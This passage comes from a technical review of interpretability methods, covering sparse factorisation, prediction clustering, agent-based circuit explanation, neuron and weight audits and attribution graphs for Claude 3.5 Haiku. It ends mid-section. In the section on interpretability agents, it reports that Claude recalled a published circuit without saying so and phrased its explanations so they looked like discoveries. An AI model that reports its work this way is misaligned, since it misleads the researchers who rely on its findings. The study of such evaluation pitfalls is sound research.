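*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original weights. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. This creates a row of new units between A and B. Each unit connects the inputs where its column of A is nonzero to the outputs where its row of B is nonzero. Researchers can score and ablate these units like any other nodes.

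An algorithm fits A and B by adjusting them in turn to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is the matrix's input on a sample of ordinary text and the total number of nonzero entries is fixed. This puts the accuracy where the model needs it. A variant that uses no text and compares AB directly with W came closer to the original weights (a relative error of 0.37 instead of 0.42 when 75% sparse), but at high sparsity the model predicted text less well.

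The team first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, an accurate replacement needed only a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for a transcoder. On greater-than, IOI, docstring and gendered-pronoun tasks, circuits from the replacement needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits at equal loss, both to preserve the behaviour and to disrupt it when removed. Exact factorisations of W into dense matrices also needed more edges than the replacement, so the advantage comes from sparsity rather than factorisation itself.

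A circuit with fewer edges may still have too many to read. A GPT-2 output matrix has about 2.4 million weights, and the main setting keeps half that many entries in A and B. Yan and colleagues' analysis of a greater-than circuit had about 767 units per layer. If the main setting has a similar number, each unit has around 1,500 edges, and a circuit of ten units has about 15,000.

Errors accumulate when the whole model is replaced. Factorising all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model that the team trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. The two models had circuits of similar size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. The factorised model did better on the IOI and docstring tasks, where removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt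 its performance.

That comparison doesn't show whether factorising can replace OpenAI's method of sparse training. Both models kept about a third of their weights, a far larger share than OpenAI's sparsest models did, and Yan and colleagues trained theirs without OpenAI's limit on activity.

It is also unclear here, though less so, which model has been explained, because the replacement approximates the original, fine-tuning moves it further away, and the circuit scores compare each circuit with its own replacement. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that a matrix has many sparse factorisations, so a different starting point or sample of text could produce different units. Of the six units they examined closely in the greater-than circuit, four appeared to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. In the 27-billion-parameter model they replaced only one matrix.

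### Splitting the weights before choosing a task

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also take the weights apart, but they learn the parts based on which ones are necessary on each input. Their method writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are necessary on any given input. Ablating the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

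The adversary guards against worst-case failures like the one in the IOI circuit's completeness test. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, any explanation built from them is about the original model.

So far the method has decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to trace two behaviours, choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing brackets, and to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions. The decomposition covers the whole model, but they still had to choose which behaviours to study. The method may be difficult to scale. When Yan and colleagues applied it to a single GPT-2 matrix, the loss stayed too high to compare circuits fairly, and they had to use a modified version.

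### Finding behaviours by clustering predictions

All of these methods make it easier to study a behaviour that someone has already thought of. An older idea is to let the model's internals determine the list of behaviours. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns many separate skills, and that two predictions which use the same skill should depend on the same weights. They tested this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings:

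1. Collect 10,000 tokens that the model predicts correctly with a probability above 90%.
2. For each one, calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect that prediction.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients. A small angle suggests that the two predictions rely on the same weights.
4. Sort the predictions into 400 groups with small angles between their members.

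Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason, but one group contained different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. The method assumes that each prediction uses a single skill. Michaud and colleagues consider this unlikely because most tokens become easier to predict at several different model sizes. They also describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

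Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, added an automatic search for a circuit in each group. They used up to 100,000 predictions from Pythia-70M and tried grouping them by activity and by estimated causal effect as well as by gradient. This produced thousands of groups, each with a circuit whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features, without anyone writing a task.

This method does not rely on people to think of behaviours to study, but it still restricts which ones are included. The researchers used only confident, correct predictions. They also excluded any prediction that merely repeats a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, because these would otherwise have dominated the sample.

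Some groups also combined several mechanisms. In one, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit contained one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for cases with an object in between, as in "They asked us to". In another group, the model continues sequences, using a general mechanism for counting up and several that recognise particular patterns. Marks and colleagues rightly present both examples as insights from the circuits, but both groups they examine in detail were mixtures of mechanisms.

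They left open how to evaluate the full set of circuits, and the question apparently remains open. According to the September 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the reported cases "do not quantify the pipeline's yield". Nobody knows what share of the thousands of circuits is faithful, or what share a person could understand.

Circuit size is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues say circuits of this kind have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. A stricter threshold gives smaller circuits. Marks and colleagues found one with 67 features in a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions from their biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They examined all 67 features and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on professions rose from 62% to 89%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. A circuit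 of this size can therefore be useful, at least when a person examines every feature in it.

### Successors from 2026

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) later refined parts of this pipeline. It starts from Marks and colleagues' groups, merges features that play the same role in a circuit, and then looks for features that keep being merged across circuits. For the numbered sequences, this produced one set of features for recognising an opening bracket and another for detecting repetition.

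*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) clusters the possible continuations of a single prompt jointly by meaning and internal activity, because a model can reach similar answers in different ways. Rai and colleagues do something comparable with the prompts of a single task. Both approaches divide up a prompt or task that a person has supplied, so they describe known behaviours in more detail but don't identify new ones.

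*MechRL* (2026) trains one procedure on twelve behaviours to remove edges from a model's graph. The procedure then finds circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search. If it also worked on automatically discovered groups, researchers could run it on thousands of them, but they would still have to interpret the results.

### Agents that interpret circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists automation among the field's six main research orientations. Some of this automation is simple labelling, as in *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which use language models to group and describe the features in attribution graphs. These graphs show how features influence one another on one prompt. The second method costs between $0.05 and $0.60 per graph. On 15 graphs, its groupings scored as well as human ones or slightly better.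 However, the scoring was also automated, and scores of this kind can be high even for networks with random weights.

An agent can choose its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit, and studies one component at a time. In each round, it reviews the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments, such as activation patching on prompts it designs. It ran an average of 14 experiments per component. Claude then groups components with similar roles.

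The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits with between 8 and 64 parts, including greater-than, acronyms, and IOI in two models. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether each explanation matched the published one. The agent did fairly well by this measure, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass. The researchers also found several reasons to distrust the measure.

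The published answer can be doubtful. Tigges and colleagues labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent disagreed. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the agent may have been marked down for a correct answer.

The model doing the analysis may also have memorised the answer. When asked directly, without any experiments, Claude listed the IOI circuit's heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude didn't mention this during the analysis and usually avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so its explanations looked like discoveries. Even for a circuit it hadn't memorised, it could guess a plausible algorithm from the task alone.

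Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test how much it relied on evidence. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have detected the pattern despite the noise or filled in the gaps from memory.

### Swapping heads to test a grouping

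Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. The test swaps the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what they copy. The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities across 40 prompts.

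A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is near 1 for a tight, separate group and negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. The averages were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
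|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The test clearly separates published groupings from random ones. It also shows a gap between the agent and human experts on three of the five circuits. On four of the five, higher-scoring groupings tended to match the published ones more closely.

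Even the published groupings score low on a scale that goes up to 1. A score of 0.21 means that a typical head is about a fifth closer to its own group than to the next. Either the experts' categories are loose or the distance is a rough measure of function. One possible problem with the distance is that swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little, so they look alike whatever they do. The test also checks only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it described every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

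### Agents on networks with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested the descriptions themselves in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 of the small networks from InterpBench, which follow known programs. They left out the IOI networks because a language model might remember the answer. A language model agent had to assign each of 163 parts one of five roles, describe the part in words, and work out what each network does. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

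| Agent's language model | Role correct | Description score | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time, which makes the role scores less impressive. Descriptions were harder, and the best agent earned only 59% of the available marks on circuits that averaged two parts.

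The stronger models usually began with a sensible hypothesis. Most failures came later, when the agent designed an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled the question. This is a problem because a plausible but poorly tested explanation is the kind a hurried human reader is most likely to accept.

On a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the agent with Claude explained 8 of 10 parts correctly, and the one with GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Results on networks with known answers can't show whether agents would do as well on larger natural circuits, and good results on published circuits may again come from memory. Newer language models have replaced all those used in the two studies, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Better models will also have been trained on more interpretability papers, which makes published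 circuits even less suitable as a test.

### Coverage, circuit size and human checking

| Method | Behaviours covered | Circuit size | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Two Python tasks | In one case, similar to the 12-node quote circuit | Choose the task, the node and the change |
| Sparse post-training | Copying, IOI, greater-than, docstrings | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the original | Choose the task and interpret the circuit |
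| Sparse weight decomposition | IOI, greater-than, docstrings, pronouns | Fewer edges than a transcoder, but perhaps 1,500 per unit | Choose the task and interpret the units |
| Clustering predictions | Thousands of groups in a 70-million-parameter model | From dozens of features to thousands | Judge the groups and interpret the circuits |
| Agents | Six published circuits in one study, 84 small programs and one addition circuit in another | 1 to 64 parts | Supply the circuit and check the explanation |

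The methods that shrink circuits have so far covered few new behaviours. Researchers have mostly applied them to tasks that circuit studies have used since 2022, though more efficiently and in larger models. Clustering is the only method here that adds many new behaviours, but its results have been checked the least.

The obvious plan is to combine these methods, using clustering to find the behaviours, a sparser model to keep the circuits small and an agent to explain them. Errors would compound across the three steps. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the clusters reflected a single mechanism, 80% of their circuits were faithful and 80% of the explanations were right, only about half of the results would be sound at every step.

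Clustering gives researchers a list of groups to sample at random, which hand-picked tasks don't, so they could estimate the share of sound results without checking thousands. If 30 of 59 sampled groups were sound, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 38% to 64%. Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day for each circuit they read by hand, so checking 59 groups at that rate would take about three months. The estimate would apply only to the predictions that were clustered, which so far have been ones the model got right.

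## Audits of randomly chosen neurons and weights

Researchers have a complete list of a language model's neurons and weights, unlike its behaviours, which nobody has listed and so can't be drawn at random. They can therefore examine every neuron or weight, or a random sample, and report what share they can explain. This design prevents them from choosing favourable cases, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. For GPT-2 XL, published figures range from under 2% of neurons to about 70%.

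### OpenAI's audit of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, examined all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activity on each token of a set of passages.
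3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity. A perfect match scores 1, and an explanation that doesn't help scores about 0.

The explanations of 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, the standard. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but describes most of them as not very interesting. Typical scores were far lower. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average of 0.147 for layer 10.

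A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 missed the meaning, or that GPT-4 found it but still predicted the neuron's activity badly. OpenAI reported that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and that more capable language models earned higher average scores. The 1.7% figure therefore reflects GPT-4's limits in 2023 as well as the neurons themselves.

### Cammarata's essay

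Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 audit, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons have a clear meaning and that researchers missed it because of poor tools and wrong expectations.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described it as responding to two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These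 results are good evidence for the new description, since "cats and cars" would not predict a response to a pool table. But this neuron wasn't chosen at random, so it can't show how common such neurons are.

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings is "recursive generalisation", in which a developing neuron extends from one pattern to related ones. In an example quoted in the newsletter thezvi, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would represent unrelated things.

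The essay's statistical evidence comes from two language models. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata counted "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, which can respond to different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

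Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Other researchers can't repeat the count without a full account of how he judged each neuron.

### From 1.7% to 70%

A sample of 500 is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. If a share p of n randomly drawn neurons have one main meaning, the 95% margin of error is

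1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.04

The true share is therefore probably between 66% and 74%, provided Cammarata judged the sampled neurons correctly. If only 1.7% of all neurons met his criterion, a sample of 500 would contain about eight or nine, not 350. The 2023 audit covered every neuron, so it has no sampling error. Chance can't explain the difference between the two results, but changes in the criterion and the tools might.

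The 2023 audit required an explanation to predict a neuron's activity, while the 2026 audit only required the neuron to have one main meaning and allowed offshoots. Suppose a neuron responds to legal language, but only to some of the words in a contract. "Legal language" is a fair summary of its main meaning, but token-by-token predictions based on that summary would often be wrong. This neuron could easily pass the 2026 audit and fail the 2023 one. The 2023 audit also relied on GPT-4, while Cammarata had help from much stronger AI models.

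Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is harder still, because the model and the unit also differ. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that it is not an "apples-to-apples jump". If 10% of poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) lack a single main job, the share of neurons with at least one such pole is between 10% (if both poles always fail together) and 20% (if they never do). So 80% to 90% of neurons have a single main job at each pole, but those two jobs could be unrelated.

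Earlier work at Anthropic shows how much the criterion matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that 2022 research, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models, and for 60% in models with a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each neuron). The 35% figure is about 20 times the 1.7% from OpenAI's audit a year later, which used a stricter criterion and a different model, GPT-2 XL.

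A fair comparison would apply both criteria to the same 500 neurons with the same tools. It would also need a control, because people are good at finding links between unrelated things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's argument with an invented neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things, including red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. However, a determined reader might find a similar link in almost any short list.

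Researchers could measure this by mixing the texts that activate two unrelated neurons and presenting them to the judges as the texts of one neuron. If the judges often found one main meaning in these mixed sets, the 70% figure would be much less impressive. This control is worth running because Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

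### Loose criteria and incomplete explanations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata anticipates this objection in the essay, arguing that calling a neuron polysemantic often means the observer has not yet found a good explanation. In one frontier model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. Even if a neuron means two or three things, he says, we should treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because there is a reason the network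 treats them as similar. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

This dispute is partly about words, though the choice of words has practical consequences. Recursive generalisation may explain how one neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but the neuron still has two meanings for an engineer who uses it to detect one of them, because the other will cause false alarms.

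The audit also doesn't settle whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and neuron polysemanticity are separate claims. For example, a network could store more features than its residual stream has dimensions even if each neuron responded to only one thing. A comment on that post makes a point close to Cammarata's, that a model may use concepts people don't recognise. For instance, a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might see no pattern in a direction that tracks entropy.

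Nanda's other objection would apply even if Cammarata had labelled every neuron correctly. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

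Cammarata answers that understanding a network is like solving a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. If so, understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. He also expects bigger models to have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise. But he calls his most optimistic conclusion, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative". Unlike a jigsaw puzzle, a network has no picture to check against, and nobody has yet understood enough of a large model to see whether the explanations of its parts fit together.

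### From a neuron's responses to a model's behaviour

Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't tell us what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Its responses would look the same in either case, so researchers would have to change its activity and see how the output changes. Cammarata seems to agree that a neuron's responses don't fully explain it. He writes that he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", and that what a neuron lets through matters more than what it responds to.

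*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best 0.6% of OpenAI's neuron explanations in two ways. The first test checked whether the neuron was active on the text that the explanation described and inactive on other text. The second used activation patching, which should change how the model handles years, for example, if the neuron represents years. The explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the expected effect on the output. So even the small share of neurons that passed the 2023 audit were not reliable components for a circuit.

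A behaviour also depends on many neurons. In the sparse-activity model trained on children's stories, predicting the word "eat" depended on 11 neurons. If researchers understand 90% of a model's neurons, and a behaviour uses 11 neurons of average difficulty, the chance that they understand all 11 is 0.9^11, or about 31%. If they understand 70%, the chance is about 2%. For a behaviour that uses 50 neurons, it is about 0.5% even at 90%. Researchers may not need to understand every neuron to explain a behaviour usefully, but they can understand most of a model's neurons and still have gaps in their explanations of most behaviours.

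Even with a label for every neuron, researchers would not know how the neurons interact. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and its circuits can involve far more than two neurons at a time. Researchers can narrow down the possible interactions by following the weights and studying which neurons are active together. Clear labels would make this ordinary work of finding circuits easier, but would not replace it.

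Although a random sample estimates the typical neuron well, it can also miss small groups of important neurons, which may be what a safety researcher cares about most. If 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons (about 307) handled some dangerous behaviour, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of including none of them (0.999^500).

### A stricter test on single weights

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim applied a stricter standard to even smaller parts in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They drew nonzero weights uniformly at random from the MLP layers of four models. The two weight-sparse models were OpenAI's Python model and one trained on simple English stories. The two dense models were Pythia-70M and a counterpart of the story model with the same architecture.

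For each weight, they asked when it matters:

1. They set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token.
2. They collected the places that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read these and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to be true where the weight matters and false elsewhere.
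4. They tested each function by keeping the weight only where the function was true.

The main measure in the last step is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L_0 − L)

where L is the loss of the normal model, L_0 is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight is kept only where the function is true. A second measure, the inverse, is the same calculation with the weight kept only where the function is false. A good function has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it passes at 0.75. A function that is true at more than half of all tokens is disqualified, because it could succeed just by being broad.

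For one weight in the Python model, the function was true on the words `import` and `from`. Removing the weight raised the loss by only 0.00042. Restoring it only on those two words reversed the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

The researchers then tested each weight's best function on new text. A weight counted toward the robust rate, the strictest result, only if the function's average score on ten further samples reliably exceeded the threshold.

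| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The two story models provide the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one's robust rate is more than six times the dense one's. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on repeated testing. Without any testing on new text, Pythia-70M's rate would have been 12%, or 30 times as high. It is unclear whether Cammarata's figures would hold up in a similar test.

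Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also repeated the test with three other language models writing the functions. Pass rates were higher when stronger language models wrote the functions, by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four tested models stayed the same. Better AI tools alone could therefore explain much of a rise like the one for GPT-2 XL.

The 15% figure is more informative than the paper's conclusion that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. That conclusion counts the zeros, which contribute nothing and so need no explaining. About 99% of the Python model's weights are zero, so about 99% would count as explained even if none of the nonzero weights made sense.

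That figure could be too low, because the functions can only describe nearby tokens. They can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight with that role would fail. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight. On the other hand, a passing function describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

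The weights also show how much a neuron's label can leave out. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six respond to speech verbs and raise the neuron's activity. Three respond to verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and lower it. Of the rest, seven respond to punctuation, three to specific words or phrases, and one to "would" and "could". The label "speech verbs" gives no indication that punctuation affects the neuron. Not all of these descriptions passed the test, and the researchers chose this neuron as an illustration.

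## Studies of deployed frontier models

Circuit researchers have mostly studied small or old models, with the Chinchilla study as an early exception. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a model that its customers were using at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing how a model arrives at a single answer, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model rather than its best, but it could write rhyming verse, work in several languages and refuse harmful requests, none of which GPT-2 Small can do reliably.

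### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another, and finally the output, when the model processed one prompt. Building one takes six steps:

1. Train a stand-in for the MLPs. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
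2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Correct the replacement model for the chosen prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Copy the attention patterns from the real model's run and hold them fixed.
4. Calculate the edges. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.
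5. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those that play a similar role.

After step 3, the corrected model is guaranteed by construction to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. In a harder test without the correction, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues limited this test to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, so error nodes must make up more of Haiku's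 activity.

An error node has no inputs and no interpretation, so tracing stops there. When the team asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one acronym prompt, the trade-off looked like this:

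| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A high score doesn't mean anyone understands those features. Many graphs are larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

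### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "Austin" in the graph. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

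The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked it by changing activity inside the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

The most convincing check was to swap one state's features for another's. The team built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Damage to almost any important part of a model can spoil an answer, but it is unlikely to produce the specific different answer the researchers predicted. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't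 US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Other checks are less demanding than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and looked only at the direction of the effect. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Within the range they changed, the intervention method forces effects on other features to match the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

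In a broader test on pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate after many layers.

### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is hard to quantify. They call the published examples success cases and "a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They offer the examples as evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

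Anthropic's announcement of the two papers describes the subject as simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This is consistent with the more modest description, since a task can illustrate an important behaviour without being from a fair sample of prompts, but only the more modest description is relevant to coverage.

The estimate is valuable because few interpretability teams publish any failure rate. But it doesn't measure task coverage, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The rate could be higher or lower on the prompts that customers send. If 100 prompts were drawn at random from ordinary use and the results were judged against a written standard for success, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

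Some failures to find a feature are also hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features changed how the line ended, which is good evidence of planning. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

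### One graph per prompt

A circuit for a task has to work on many prompts, so researchers can test it on new ones. An attribution graph covers one output token on one prompt, and its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to that prompt. Analysing a thousand prompts would produce a thousand graphs, and there is no standard way to count the mechanisms they contain.

To combine graphs, researchers would have to recognise the same mechanism in two of them, which is difficult because the features are specific to certain contexts. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the model's activity, had even more specialised features. Two graphs can therefore contain different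 features even if the model uses the same mechanism on both prompts. This resembles the phantom specialisation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, except that their circuits had the same set of possible nodes.

The team also studied the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same on every prompt, most of which were hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection that has no effect because they are never active together.

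The researchers had more success with addition. Because they could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, they could chart exactly when each feature was active, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features that favour numbers ending in 5. Coverage is well defined for this task because every prompt can be listed. Running the full list also helped the researchers find mistakes in their labels. From ordinary text alone, they had taken a feature for 6 + 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

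### Fixed attention patterns

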